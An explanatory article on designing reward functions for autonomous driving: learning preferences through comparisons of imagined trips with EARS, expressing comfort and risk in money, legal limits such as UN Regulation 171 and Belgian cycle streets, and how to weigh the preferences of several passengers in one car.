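In the first stage, two language models discuss the task, one playing a person with a stake in the outcome and the other a facilitator. Their discussion produces a short list of features that the software can measure, with a plausible range for each. In the second stage, a program generates trips by picking random totals within those ranges. A person might have to choose between a 20-minute trip with two hard stops and a 17-minute trip with nine.

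The two trips differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare. Many sets of weights will fit the answers given so far, and the program picks the next pair of trips whose ranking varies most across those sets. The answer then rules out the sets that rank the two trips the other way.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on three simulated tasks: pandemic rules, insulin doses and Pan and colleagues' motorway traffic. They scored how closely the learned reward's ranking of 500 simulated runs matched that of a known true reward, where 1 means the same order and about 0 means no relationship. When the answers came from one true traffic reward that favoured high average speed, EARS scored 0.90. A language model that directly wrote a reward function scored 0.67 when given only a description of the task, and 0.94 when also given a realistic description of the goal.

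The other traffic reward balanced speed against safe distances, which is closer to the trade-off between speed and comfort. When a language model answered the questions from a realistic written description of the goal, EARS scored about zero, while direct prompting scored 0.27. A much more detailed description raised EARS to only 0.20. EARS did far better on insulin doses, scoring 0.85 from the realistic description, compared with 0.27 for direct prompting. Evidently, a written description can be too vague about a trade-off for either method to recover it.

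No people answered the questions in these tests. With error-free answers generated from the true reward, EARS used a thousand, which would take one person nearly three hours at ten seconds each. Some imaginary trips may also be physically impossible, such as a quick drive across town with no acceleration, and it is unclear whether people can compare these sensibly. The researchers also did not train policies on the learned rewards. This matters because training is meant to find the best run, and two rewards can rank most runs alike but differ on which is best.

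### Putting a price on comfort

Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term in money, which would give designers a common unit. Suppose passengers value their time at $20 an hour, or 0.56 cents a second. Suppose also that they would pay 3 cents for a 150 m drive whose acceleration peaks at 1 m/s² instead of 2, if both drives took the same time. The gentler drive actually takes 8.8 seconds longer, which is worth 4.9 cents, so they would choose the faster one. The best drive for them would peak at about 1.8 m/s².

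Prices also make it easier to spot an unreasonable weight. If a statistical life is valued at $11.6 million and a passenger's time at $20 an hour, a manoeuvre that saves one passenger one second is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of a death by less than about one in two billion. In Gigaflow's reward, a collision at 10 m/s (22 mph) is penalised as much as arriving one second late at about 1,200 goals, counting only the goal bonus lost to the delay. That much delay is worth less than $7, and repairs alone after such a crash would cost far more.

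Finding the right prices is harder. How much people will pay depends on their income as well as on how much they dislike the ride. If another passenger valued an hour at $80 and would still pay 3 cents for the gentler drive, the best peak would double to 3.7 m/s². An operator that set one price for everyone would have to decide whose income to use. Passengers' payments also leave out the risks and delays that pedestrians and other drivers face, so the designer would need to price those separately.

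### Limits on anyone's choice

The law limits what anyone in the car can choose. UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems like Tesla's, limits how hard the car may accelerate sideways. In *Article 39*, Tesla asks for exemptions that would let FSD exceed this limit and, in some traffic, the detected speed limit. As evidence, it reports 55% to 75% fewer sideways accelerations of 3 m/s² or more with FSD than when people drove its cars manually with active safety features on. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic density or weather, and drivers may use FSD on easier roads.

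Some laws protect people outside the car from the preferences of those inside it. A passenger in a hurry might well want the car to overtake a cyclist, but drivers may not do this on Belgian cycle streets. In Johanna.be's test, the car repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on these streets, and the supervising driver stopped several of the attempts.

Speeding also benefits some people and harms others. On a 500 m street, driving at 44 km/h instead of 30 saves the passengers 19 seconds but more than doubles the car's braking distance, which mostly endangers pedestrians and cyclists. Asking only passengers how fast they want to go would leave those people out.

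People in the same car may also disagree. Tesla stores the speed profile with the driver's other settings, so the driver's preference sets the ride for everyone. Suppose the driver's ideal peak acceleration is 2 m/s², two passengers would each prefer 1 m/s², and all three value time equally. Minimizing the sum of their penalties gives a peak of 1.15 m/s², while a vote gives 1 m/s². If one passenger is prone to motion sickness, that person may have the strongest claim to set the balance, since the gentler drive adds only 8.8 seconds to a 150 m trip.
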